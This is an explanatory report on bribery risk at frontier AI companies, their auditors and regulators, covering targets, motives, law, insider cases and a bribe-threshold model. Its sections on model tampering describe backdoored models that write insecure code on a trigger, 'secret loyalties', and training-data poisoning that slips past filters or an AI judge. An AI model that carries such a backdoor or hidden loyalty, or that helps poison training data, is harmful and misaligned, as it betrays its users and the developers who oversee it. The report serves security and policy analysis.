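# Bribery and corruption risk at frontier AI developers, their auditors and their regulators

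## Who could be bribed at or around an AI company, and for what?

Bribery is offering or taking something of value in return for a breach of duty. A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders could bribe anyone who controls its finished models, the unpublished know-how behind them or early information about its releases. Auditors who may have to vouch for the company's safety, and regulators who may have to decide whether to act against it, could also be bribed to influence their judgement.

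An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's systems, premises or decisions, including employees, contractors and visiting auditors. An outside payment is anything of value that someone other than the employer gives to influence a person's work, such as cash, a job offer, shares, an investment or a favour. It becomes a bribe when the payer offers it, or the recipient takes it, in return for a breach of duty. There is little public evidence of bribes at AI companies, and most writing on the subject describes opportunity and motive rather than proven payments.

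### What each group can deliver

Researchers and engineers are the most obvious targets. Those who work on training can reach the code, the data and the model weights, which are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that junior technical staff have this access but are less visible inside the organisation than executives. Researchers also know algorithmic secrets, the unpublished knowledge of how to train and run models well. Some of this knowledge is recorded in code and documents, but some is only in people's heads, so a researcher could pass it on without leaving a trace in download logs.

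Security and IT staff may know little about how a model works, but they administer accounts and decide which alerts to investigate. A bribed employee could give someone else access or ignore an alert.

Executives can override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might question it. Banerjee and Aarne discuss these powers mainly because a chief executive might subvert a model for personal ends, but the same powers would be just as useful to an outsider who bribed an executive.

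Contractors often have the same permissions as employees. A cleaner has no login to the training systems but spends hours alone in the building, and could be bribed to plant a device or photograph a whiteboard.

An auditor is an outside party that checks a developer's safety or security claims and reports on them; one that only tests models is called an evaluator. Auditors can take bribes to leak what they see, as any insider can, or to report the conclusion the briber wants.

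Government officials control inspections, enforcement and the timing of both, and they may also hold secrets. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) recommends that developers describe their defences against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because publishing the details could show a malicious insider how to get around them. The annex would state roughly how many people hold each level of access, how the company monitors them and what its penetration tests found. If an official sold the annex, it could help the buyer decide whom to approach next.

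### What a payer might want

The weights are the most valuable thing a bribe could buy. A buyer who obtains them can strip out the safety training and run the model beyond the developer's control. Andrew Grotto, a former White House cyber official, told Axios that a thief with a chipmaker's secrets still has to build the hardware, whereas stolen code can be used almost at once (*Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle*, 2024). That is truer of algorithmic secrets than of the weights of a very large model, which need a great deal of computing power to run.

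A briber might instead want to use a model without obtaining a copy, and could pay an employee to run the queries. Developers run their newest systems internally before release, and some staff work with "helpful-only" versions that lack the usual safety filters. Delaney and colleagues list large cyberattacks and bioweapons development among the harms that insiders could cause with such systems.

Staff could also be bribed for advance knowledge of releases. Anthropic used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, internally from 24 February 2026 and announced the model on 7 April. For those six weeks, its staff had information that would have been useful to a rival planning its own launch or an investor holding shares in software companies.

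A bribe could also pay for tampering with a model, which is a more unusual aim. Banerjee and Aarne give the fullest account of this. They distinguish model sabotage, which makes a model less capable or less efficient, from model subversion, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. A subverted model may have a backdoor, so that it acts normally until it meets a trigger, such as a particular phrase or signs that it is working on US government code, and then writes subtly insecure software. A more advanced form of subversion is the secret loyalty, in which the model pursues the attacker's interests across many situations without any trigger.

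Someone who wants to poison a model's training data could bribe an insider for access that outsiders lack. In pre-training, the model learns from enormous datasets, many of them public. An outsider can poison these by posting text online, but cannot tell whether the text will survive the developer's filters or have the intended effect. In post-training, the developer shapes the model's behaviour with smaller, mostly private datasets. Poisoning those generally requires an insider, who can also read the filtering code and write data that passes the filters.

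Poisoning a model need not take much data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers backdoored models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters with 250 malicious documents, although frontier models are far bigger and the result concerned pre-training. *Phantom Transfer*, which they also cite, tested post-training data and found that an AI judge failed to filter out the poisoned samples even when told exactly how the attack worked. Cruder methods are easier to catch. Random changes to the weights cause a sudden drop in performance compared with saved copies, and ordinary capability tests tend to reveal sabotage. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and replaces the real one with it, which would take someone with permission to replace the file.

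Banerjee and Aarne consider backdoors feasible already. They are more cautious about secret loyalties, because they judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for a third party, though later models might acquire both. Backdoors are therefore the more realistic target for a bribe today. Secret loyalties may become possible later, which is a reason to decide now who can access post-training data.

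Bribes can also buy decisions. A company facing a costly delay might pay for a favourable safety finding, an employee's or auditor's silence about a risk, or a regulator's choice not to enforce. Monitoring that might catch someone stealing files would not detect these bribes, because no files are taken.

### Who would pay

States have the strongest combination of motive and money. Banerjee and Aarne rate them most likely to attack a model's integrity and rate insiders moderately likely. They note that the two categories overlap when an intelligence service recruits an employee. Fear of exposure restrains states somewhat, because discovery harms diplomatic relations and may provoke retaliation. Developers' defences restrain them less. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, quoted by Delaney and colleagues, excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats its security standard was meant to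 stop.

Rival companies want the same goods for commercial reasons. In September 2026 three US agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from US models since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The alleged method was distillation, in which a developer queries a stronger model and uses the answers to improve a weaker one. Distillation needs no insider, so the allegation is evidence of demand, not bribery. It also suggests a limit on what a rival would pay an employee, because the rival has no reason to pay a bribe for what it can extract by querying the model.

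Criminals are more likely to want model weights, data or access to install ransomware than a tampered model. Banerjee and Aarne considered a scheme in which someone biases a model towards recommending certain shares and trades ahead of its advice, but concluded that simpler crimes make more money for less effort. Investors could pay for early news of a release or a failed test, and those who already own part of a developer gain when its audit goes well.

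The audited company itself is also a likely payer. It could reward an auditor for a clean report or an official for leniency. Its security team would have no reason to look for such a payment, because the recipient would be betraying the public or the regulator rather than the company.

### Bribes, conflicts of interest, theft and coercion

Discussions of "insider threat" tend to merge four different things. In a bribe, an outsider pays and a person breaches a duty in return.

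A conflict of interest is a personal stake that could bias a person's judgement, whether or not anyone intends a bribe. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) discloses one. Several of its authors work for Irregular, a company that tests and audits AI systems for frontier developers, and two of them co-founded it and hold equity. The paper recommends auditing protocols for AI companies, which could enlarge Irregular's market. Nobody paid for a conclusion, and independent reviewers checked the recommendations for signs of the conflict. Disclosure and outside review are sensible ways to handle a conflict of interest, but they would do little about a secret payment.

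An insider can steal for personal gain without an outsider proposing it, as when an engineer copies files to found a company or impress the next employer. Insiders who act under coercion or out of ideology may gain nothing. Axios describes employees whose authoritarian home governments press them into spying, and Banerjee and Aarne add political conviction and personal grievance as motives. Better pay might make a bribe less tempting, but it wouldn't help an engineer whose relatives abroad are being threatened. A single case can mix these motives, as when a thief later finds a buyer or a government both threatens and pays an employee.

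### Job offers and investments as payment

A bribe can be a well-paid job given after the favour, not just money paid before it. Such a job fits both "anything of value" in the U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses* and "financial or other advantage" in the UK's *Bribery Act 2010*.

A bribe paid through a job offer also looks innocent. AI researchers change employers often and for large sums, so a generous offer attracts no attention, and the payer can include payment for a stolen design in the salary or share grant. The recipient breaches their duty before leaving and is paid afterwards under an ordinary employment contract. Investments can work similarly. A fund that backs an official's relative or an auditor's side company at a generous valuation gives that official or auditor a benefit, and its partners can say they liked the business. In either case, the two sides may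 never state the exchange aloud, so a prosecutor has to prove it from timing and conduct. An offer with no such understanding behind it is not a bribe, though an auditor negotiating for a job with the company under audit has an obvious conflict of interest.

The United States and its Five Eyes partners have warned that Chinese military intelligence uses cover companies and online job platforms to reach people with privileged information, as ICIJ reported in *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*. According to an FBI official cited by the law firm Steptoe in *FBI Warns of Evolving Tactics in Trade Secret Theft and Economic Espionage*, a supposed consulting firm first asks for something harmless, such as a research paper or a policy analysis, and then seeks classified data or proprietary company information. A target who has already accepted a fee for the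 early work may then have a reason to hide it.

### The law and its penalties

US federal law is clearest about federal officials. It is a crime to corruptly offer them anything of value, or for them to seek or accept it, in return for influence over an official act or for a breach of official duty, including a failure to act. Officials include people acting on behalf of a federal agency in an official function, so an evaluator working for a government body might count as one, while an evaluator hired by the developer ordinarily would not. The Justice Department's *Criminal Resource Manual* distinguishes a bribe, which is given in exchange for an official act, from a gratuity, which is given as thanks afterwards or only to win favour. The maximum prison sentence is 15 years for a bribe and two for a gratuity.

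The main federal bribery statute does not cover an engineer who takes money from a rival. Many states have commercial-bribery laws, though their terms vary, and federal prosecutors can charge "honest-services" fraud, a form of mail or wire fraud that deprives someone of the loyal service they are owed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bribery, Kickbacks, and Self-Dealing* (2020), courts have applied it to private employees, but since the Supreme Court's decision in *Skilling v. United States* it covers only bribes and kickbacks that violate a fiduciary duty (a legal duty of loyalty), so an undisclosed conflict of interest is not enough.

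The meaning of that duty is unclear, and lawyers at Jenner & Block (2010) warned soon after *Skilling* that the ambiguity could produce inconsistent results. A senior researcher plausibly owes such a duty to the company. It is much less certain that a contract cleaner does, or an auditor whose real obligation is to the public. If an insider sells confidential business information, prosecutors can also use ordinary fraud law, because courts treat that information as property. Congress has passed separate statutes on bank bribery and on the independence of bank examinations, but no equivalent statutes cover AI developers and their auditors.

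Trade-secret law applies with or without a bribe. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* provision punishes anyone who takes, copies or alters a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government, and a companion offence covers theft for commercial benefit. Both also cover a buyer who knows the secret is stolen. It is less clear which law covers planting a backdoor for a private payer. Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking law, but know of no case that has tested whether it covers an employee who subverts a model through legitimate access.

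| Offence | Maximum for a person | Maximum for an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| US: bribery of a federal official | 15 years; fine of up to three times the bribe, or the ordinary maximum if higher | Fine on the same basis |
| US: gratuity to a federal official | 2 years and a fine | Fine |
| US: mail or wire fraud, including honest services | 20 years and a fine (more if a bank is affected) | Fine |
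| US: economic espionage | 15 years and $5 million | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |
| US: trade-secret theft | 10 years and a fine | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |
| UK: giving or taking a bribe | 10 years and an unlimited fine | Unlimited fine |
| UK: failure to prevent bribery | Does not apply | Unlimited fine |

The UK Act covers public and private work without drawing a comparable line between them. It applies to any public function, business activity or job that a person is expected to perform in good faith or impartially, or that puts the person in a position of trust. This includes the work of both engineers and auditors. States also pay insiders, and the Act provides a defence for conduct necessary to the work of Britain's own intelligence services.

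Section 7 of the UK Bribery Act 2010 makes a company liable when someone who performs services for it bribes another person to win business or a business advantage for the company. The company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. The offence reaches foreign companies that carry on part of their business in the UK, wherever the bribery takes place. A US developer with a British operation could therefore be liable if its consultant bribed an auditor to secure a launch. Section 7 does not cover taking bribes, so a developer whose engineer accepts money from a rival commits no offence under it, however weak the developer's controls.

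## What do known cases show about how insiders are recruited and paid?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have warned their staff that outsiders may try to recruit them. The Wall Street Journal described OpenAI's training sessions in October 2026, in an article that Mint republished. According to people familiar with the matter, company leaders have said that outsiders could offer staff money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. In one training scenario, a stranger who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground makes small talk with an OpenAI employee, asks about their work and turns out to be a spy. Trainers also tell a story in which a foreign intelligence service sent a woman with champagne to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia, then a second woman when he declined, and then a young man.

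Staff are also advised not to wear the OpenAI logo outside the office, and to wipe whiteboards clean in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. The training is good evidence of what security teams fear, but we can infer little from it about how often anyone makes such an approach. The Journal described no actual offer of money to an employee of an AI company.

The best-known cases at frontier AI developers concern three engineers: Linwei Ding at Google, whom a jury convicted of theft; Xuechen Li at xAI, whom his former employer sued; and Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI, who is awaiting trial. Each case involved an offer of a job elsewhere, but no court has found that an outsider paid any of these men to breach a duty.

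### Linwei Ding at Google

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the computing systems that train its AI models. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded confidential files to his personal Google Cloud account for about a year. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the files covered Google's custom AI chips, a networking card and the software that joins thousands of chips into one supercomputer. Prosecutors first counted more than 500 files and later more than 1,000. The files contained the knowledge needed to build the machines that train AI models, but no finished model.

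Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese technology company, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer. Prosecutors said in their 2024 indictment that the salary was 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800 at the time), plus a bonus and shares. NDTV Profit dates the talks to around June 2022, but Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* places the offer several months after the first uploads. Both accounts say the copying came first, so the offer may have given Ding a reason to continue but does not explain why he began.

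By December 2022 Ding was joining investor meetings for Rongshu, and in 2023 he founded a Chinese company, Zhisuan. He circulated a document that cited experience with Google's computing platform and proposed to "replicate and upgrade it". He also applied to a Chinese government-backed programme that funds technology talent. He did not tell Google about either company, and prosecutors said an intern used his identification card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China. Ding looks much more like an engineer who steals to found a company than one who sells files to a buyer. The rewards on offer were a title, shares and investors' money.

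Google's staff uncovered the scheme in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first upload. They noticed further uploads and then learned that Ding had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor event in Beijing.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He ruled that prosecutors had not proved that, during the period charged, Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The ruling matters for bribery because a state can let a start-up make the offer, and prosecutors may then struggle to prove that a recruit who dealt only with the start-up knew a government would benefit.

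The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less a day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. Each theft count carries a maximum of ten years, but the standard sentencing range in his case was zero to six months. Chhabria exceeded that range because he thought it understated the seriousness of the crime. Ding is appealing. The US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

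### Xuechen Li at xAI

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers. He helped train its model, Grok, and had access to components across the company's technology. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), the company arranged for the purchase of more than $4.7 million of his shares in June 2025 and a further $2.2 million in July. He received the second payment on 25 July. xAI alleges that on the same day he renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to a personal system, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later. xAI alleges that he admitted the copying in a handwritten document and in meetings, with his lawyer present.

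Li received the $7 million by selling shares that xAI had granted him, in sales that xAI arranged partly because it wanted to keep him. The money was not an outside payment for the files, though the timing makes it look like one. The sales could still have affected his choices, since they left him with less at stake in xAI.

If Li had an outside inducement, it was a job at OpenAI. xAI alleges that he accepted the offer before he resigned on 28 July. But OpenAI said that it made the offer on 28 July and that Li accepted by 1 August, according to the law firm Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. If OpenAI's dates are right, the alleged copying happened before any formal offer, although Li and OpenAI could already have been talking by then.

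xAI sued Li on 28 August 2025, and Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order on 2 September. Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), Li had to surrender his devices and accounts for examination. He could not work on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed the deletion of its confidential information. OpenAI revoked the offer. Li's lawyer told the court that complying with parts of the order might incriminate him in a potential criminal case, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported.

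xAI also sued OpenAI. It argued that OpenAI had used a wave of eight departures to acquire its secrets, and it pointed out that several of those who left had talked to the same OpenAI recruiter on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Lin dismissed the claims in February 2026 and gave xAI a chance to amend them. She dismissed the suit again on 15 June because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take anything, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Neither ruling decided xAI's separate case against Li.

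The February ruling suggests how hard it would be to prove that a job was a bribe. As Beck Reed Riden explain, xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the secrets or made anyone's employment conditional on handing them over. Either fact would help to distinguish a bribe from ordinary recruitment, but a careful briber would leave no record of the condition. While a company may discover that its customer list was stolen when a competitor starts calling its customers, a finished model is unlikely to expose a briber because outsiders can rarely tell whether a stolen training method contributed to it.

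### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Alfozan, a Saudi citizen who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, joined OpenAI in July 2025. On 30 September 2026, the company's security team found a thumb-sized recorder plugged into the back of a television, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). The television was in a conference room that executives used for leadership meetings and government briefings. The FBI arrested Alfozan on 9 October, and prosecutors charged him with illegally intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty.

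The criminal complaint is based partly on security footage and chatbot records, according to Hindustan Times' *Saudi OpenAI engineer arrested over hidden recording device* (2026). The footage showed Alfozan near the room many times, though he had no authority to join meetings there. He had asked a workplace AI tool where executives and outside partners met. Someone using a chatbot account associated with his wife had asked how to build a continuous recorder, improve its live listening and encrypt its memory card. Prosecutors also say he returned to the room on 5 October to look for the device, days after OpenAI had removed it.

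In November prosecutors said that his laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings and that he had recorded dozens of meetings in three weeks, at least one of them between OpenAI and a foreign government, according to Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting. He also allegedly made AI transcripts, uploaded some recordings to Dropbox and photographed a confidential partnership document, according to Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Soon after finding the recorder, OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. He allegedly collected information about the company's plans and deals, which monitoring file downloads would not protect.

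Alfozan earned a base salary of $385,000 plus substantial equity. In a filing opposing bail, prosecutors said he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026, according to the Hindustan Times (2026). The royal told him about a new Saudi AI initiative, repeatedly tried to recruit him to it and asked when he would leave OpenAI. In May 2026 the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Alfozan replied "100", which prosecutors read as full agreement, but he said he would not leave until his stock had vested.

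The filing, as reported, does not allege that anyone bribed Alfozan. It also does not allege that the royal directed him to plant the recorder or steal information, according to Cybernews' *OpenAI bugging suspect reportedly in contact with Saudi royal* (2026), which cites CNBC. The royal was offering a job in Saudi Arabia, which is not in itself a bribe. Prosecutors also noted that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for Alfozan's wife and son after the arrest, and that the Saudi consulate had offered to pay Alfozan's bail. His lawyers said the official was a relative by marriage who had not used military funds.

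Alfozan may not have been recruited. In October a law-enforcement official said the FBI was considering an economic espionage charge, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI Explores Espionage Case Against Saudi OpenAI Suspect*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report. The charge would rest on the theory that Alfozan gathered information to offer to the Saudi government later, even if nobody had recruited him. The official added that the inquiry might lead to no further charges.

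Magistrate Judge Alex Tse refused bail on 19 October because he thought Alfozan might flee. In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan was a spy, a foreign agent or a thief of trade secrets, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the latest hearing, on 24 November, Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. Tse said the case was not, at that point, a "spy story", according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. A prosecutor said at the same hearing that investigators had found 540 recordings on one device and trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. His lawyers portray him as an overcurious tinkerer and want to delay his trial, which is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

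### Cases with a known price

The clearest evidence of payment comes from technology companies that do not train frontier models. Ahmad Abouammo managed media partnerships at Twitter and passed private information about critics of the Saudi government to a Saudi official. Prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars. The official first gave him a luxury watch, and some of the money later reached him through a relative's bank account in Lebanon. A jury convicted him in 2022, and the judge originally sentenced him to 42 months in prison. He was valuable to the payer because he had access to accounts, and he didn't need a senior engineer's technical knowledge.

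In 2020 a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, offered an employee at Tesla's Nevada factory $1 million to install malicious software on the company's network. His accomplices planned to copy Tesla's data and demand a ransom for it. According to the US complaint, Kriuchkov contacted the employee over WhatsApp, took the employee and others on a trip to Lake Tahoe and paid their expenses before offering $500,000, which he later doubled. Tesla told the FBI after the employee reported the offer, and the employee helped agents record later meetings. Kriuchkov pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to the roughly ten months he had already spent in custody.

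Payments to support workers can be far smaller. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed overseas support contractors to copy customer records, then used the records to trick customers into handing over their funds. The breach affected nearly 70,000 people. Customers' lawyers later alleged that one worker at an outsourcing firm in India took $200 for each photograph of an account. Coinbase refused to pay the $20 million the criminals demanded and estimated its own costs at between $180 million and $400 million. If the alleged price is right, the bribes reflected what the workers would accept far more than the harm they could do.

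CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, dismissed an employee in 2025 for sharing pictures of his screen with outsiders. A hacking group published the images and claimed it had agreed to pay him $25,000 for access to the company's network. CrowdStrike said the hackers never breached its systems. The $25,000 figure comes from the hackers, who had reasons to exaggerate how easily they could bribe a security company's staff.

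An insider can also profit from confidential information without being recruited or paid by anyone else. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events such as the release date of a new model. These markets also give outsiders a reason to pay insiders for advance news, since anyone who learns a release date early can bet on it.

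| Case | Role | Payment or offer | Pay, where known | What the insider delivered or allegedly took | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Software engineer | Executive job at a Chinese start-up, with shares | – | Over 1,000 files on AI computing, by prosecutors' count | Google noticed uploads and learned of his Chinese company |
| Li, xAI | Early engineer | Job at OpenAI; no proven link to the alleged copying | About $7 million from share sales | Confidential files, allegedly | xAI investigated |
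| Alfozan, OpenAI | Engineer | Attempts to recruit him to a Saudi AI initiative; no alleged bribe | $385,000 base salary plus equity | Recordings of meetings, allegedly | Security team found the recorder |
| Abouammo, Twitter | Media partnerships manager | Watch and hundreds of thousands of dollars | – | Private data on Saudi critics | FBI investigation |
| Unnamed employee, Tesla | Factory employee | $1 million, refused | – | Nothing | Employee reported it |
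| Support contractors, Coinbase | Customer support | Bribes; allegedly $200 a photograph in one case | – | Customer records | Access monitoring, then a ransom demand |
| Unnamed employee, CrowdStrike | Not disclosed | $25,000, according to the hackers | – | Pictures of internal screens | Internal investigation |

### What the cases have in common

Unlike the people in the cases where the payment is known, the AI engineers Ding, Li and Alfozan could use their knowledge to get a better position elsewhere, without needing a secret payment. Pay in the industry is also high enough to hide a reward for that knowledge. In 2025, The San Francisco Standard reported that some offers to AI researchers reached nine figures over several years.

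In some cases, the order of events also differs from the training scenarios, in which a stranger at a playground finds a target, builds trust and then asks for secrets. Kriuchkov worked in roughly that way, and Abouammo received a watch before his larger payments. But Ding began copying before any offer on record, and the FBI's theory is that Alfozan collected first and looked for a buyer afterwards. Training staff only to recognise strangers does little about an engineer who intends to approach the buyer himself.

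Contractors need a separate warning because they may be bribed differently. The Coinbase workers had no valuable skills to sell to a rival and no prospect of a senior job as a reward, so the criminals paid them per item. At an AI company, the equivalent might be someone who couldn't explain how to train a model, such as an outsourced support worker who can read users' conversations or a cleaner with access to the rooms where executives meet. OpenAI's advice about whiteboards suggests that it takes the risk from cleaners seriously.

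These cases came to light in several ways. A physical search found the recorder at OpenAI, an employee reported the approach at Tesla, and monitoring of access to customer data exposed some of the Coinbase contractors. Google missed a year of uploads and acted after it noticed more. Unexplained wealth was not the first public sign in any of the three AI cases. Checking for it would work badly anyway, because some of the people being checked can sell $7 million of shares in a summer.

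### Why known cases are a biased sample

These cases became public because someone reported them, left evidence or demanded a ransom. Copying files leaves logs, and a security team can obtain a hidden recorder, but a researcher who explains a training method to a future employer over dinner may leave no evidence.

Differences in detection rates can greatly distort the record of known cases. Suppose ten insiders copy files and ten others pass on what they remember. If investigators catch half of the first group and one in ten of the second, the public will hear of five people who copied files and one who passed on information from memory. These numbers are invented, but for the same reason, a list of cases made up mostly of file transfers cannot establish that file transfers are the usual method.

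Disclosure rules also distort the sample. A company that loses customers' personal data usually has a legal duty to tell them, which is one reason the Coinbase bribes are public. A private company that loses an unpublished research method generally has no such duty, and it may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly rather than risk a trial that would reveal more about the method. Prosecutors also choose charges they can prove. Alfozan, for example, faces a charge about recording conversations, which does not require proof that he intended to pass them to anyone.

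The known prices are also biased, because successful buyers have every reason to keep what they paid secret. The Tesla employee refused the $1 million, and the $25,000 at CrowdStrike is a hacking group's claim about a deal that apparently failed, so neither figure shows what a successful buyer pays. Together with the alleged $200 at Coinbase, they show that offers vary enormously, but they aren't enough to estimate an average or a going rate for a frontier AI engineer.

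The cases also cannot establish which nationalities pose the greatest risk. Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security vulnerability and alleged that some share secrets with Beijing. Ding and Li are Chinese citizens and Alfozan is Saudi. But AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and investigators who look harder at one group will find more cases there, so three examples are very weak evidence of the rate of wrongdoing in any group.

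This list includes no bribed auditors, but that is weak reassurance, because neither the auditor nor the company that paid would report the bribe. To uncover a bribe, outsiders would have to notice that a finding was wrong and then prove that the error was deliberate.

Some security specialists believe that spies are already inside the AI companies. "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there," Randy Watt told the Wall Street Journal after Alfozan's arrest. Taken literally, that would mean about one in seven is caught, but the article gives no data to support the figure. Watt was giving an opinion based on professional experience, and his consultancy sells security assessments to companies. Aviv Nahum, who questioned in the same article whether AI companies' defences were keeping pace with their hiring, runs a start-up that sells tools for detecting insiders. Phil Venables, a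 former Google Cloud security chief who called the leading developers bigger targets, has invested in Nahum's company.

They may be right despite their commercial interests. The companies have hired thousands of people quickly, their secrets are valuable, and Ding's uploads went unnoticed for a long time at a well-resourced company. It is therefore plausible that there are undiscovered insiders, but these facts don't show how many. Early official statements about a single case deserve similar caution. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, responded to Alfozan's arrest by promising to protect American intellectual property from "foreign threats". About a month later, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had acted for a foreign government.

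## How does a bribe's size compared with salary change the risk?

The number of years' salary a bribe is worth can be a misleading guide to how hard it is to refuse. People who take a bribe keep their salary unless they are caught, and even then most can earn something elsewhere. They risk losing the difference between their current pay and what their next job would pay, plus any shares or pension they would forfeit, so two engineers on the same salary can have very different amounts to lose.

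*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) provides the standard economic model of the decision whether to take a bribe. It concerns police, auditors and other enforcers who might take money to ignore violations, but the reasoning applies to anyone who has something a briber would pay for.

### The model step by step

In the simplest version, which Olken sets out in *Corruption Lecture*, a worker earns a wage *w* and could earn *v* in another job. Someone offers a bribe *b*. With probability *p* the employer finds out, and the worker loses both the bribe and the job and earns *v* instead. Otherwise the worker keeps the wage and the bribe. An honest worker earns *w* for certain, so the two choices are equally attractive when:

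w = pv + (1 − p)(w + b)

This rearranges to:

w − v = b(1 − p)/p

The wage now appears only in the gap between *w* and *v*, the pay premium. An engineer on $700,000 who could get $690,000 elsewhere has a premium of $10,000 a year. An evaluator on $150,000 whose next best job pays $120,000 has a premium of $30,000 a year, and so has three times as much to lose.

A fuller version adds forfeitable pay, legal penalties and conscience. A self-interested person accepts when:

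(1 − p)B > p(L + F) + M

- B is the bribe.
- p is the detection probability, meaning the chance of both discovery and punishment.
- L is the pay premium and forfeitable pay that the person would lose.
- F is the penalty in money terms, including what the person would pay to avoid prison and disgrace.
- M is the moral cost, or what it would take to make up for the guilt.

The left side is the bribe multiplied by the chance of keeping it. Dividing both sides by (1 − p) gives the smallest bribe worth taking, which is (p(L + F) + M)/(1 − p). *Corruption in Developing Countries* (Olken and Pande, 2012) includes a "dishonesty cost" similar to M, but it applies only to people who escape detection, whereas M assumes people feel guilty whether or not they are caught.

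The "next best job" has to be one the person could get after the employer finds out about the bribe. If a company dismisses an engineer quietly, a rival may hire them within weeks, and L is small. A public conviction could end their career in the field, in which case L approaches their whole future salary. A briber can also remove much of L by supplying the next job.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that p is 0.3, F is $1 million and M is zero. An engineer earns a premium of $300,000 a year, expects to stay for four years and holds $2 million in unvested shares, so L is $3.2 million. An evaluator earns a premium of $20,000 a year for the same four years and holds no shares. An official has no premium but would lose a pension worth $200,000.

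| Person | L | Smallest bribe worth taking, p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | $3.2 million | $0.47 million | $1.8 million | $6.3 million |
| Engineer with double the premium | $4.4 million | $0.60 million | $2.3 million | $8.1 million |
| Evaluator | $0.08 million | $0.12 million | $0.46 million | $1.6 million |
| Official | $0.2 million | $0.13 million | $0.51 million | $1.8 million |

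Doubling the engineer's premium costs the company another $1.2 million and raises the threshold by about $0.5 million, while doubling the detection probability raises the threshold by $4.5 million. Detection has the larger effect because it makes the loss more likely and the bribe harder to keep. An official whose employer catches 60% of bribe-takers costs as much to bribe as an engineer whose employer catches 30%.

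For the evaluator, nearly all the deterrence comes from the legal penalty. Doubling the evaluator's premium would raise the threshold by only about $34,000.

The threshold also falls from $1.8 million to $0.94 million once the engineer's shares have vested. If the engineer has already decided to resign next week, there is no future pay to lose and the threshold is $0.43 million. The last weeks of a job are therefore unusually risky. For example, Xuechen Li allegedly copied xAI's files three days before he resigned.

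A briber can lower the threshold further by making sure the recipient keeps the money even after a conviction, for example by paying a relative abroad. The condition then becomes B > p(L + F) + M, and the engineer's threshold drops to $1.26 million.

### What counts as detection and punishment

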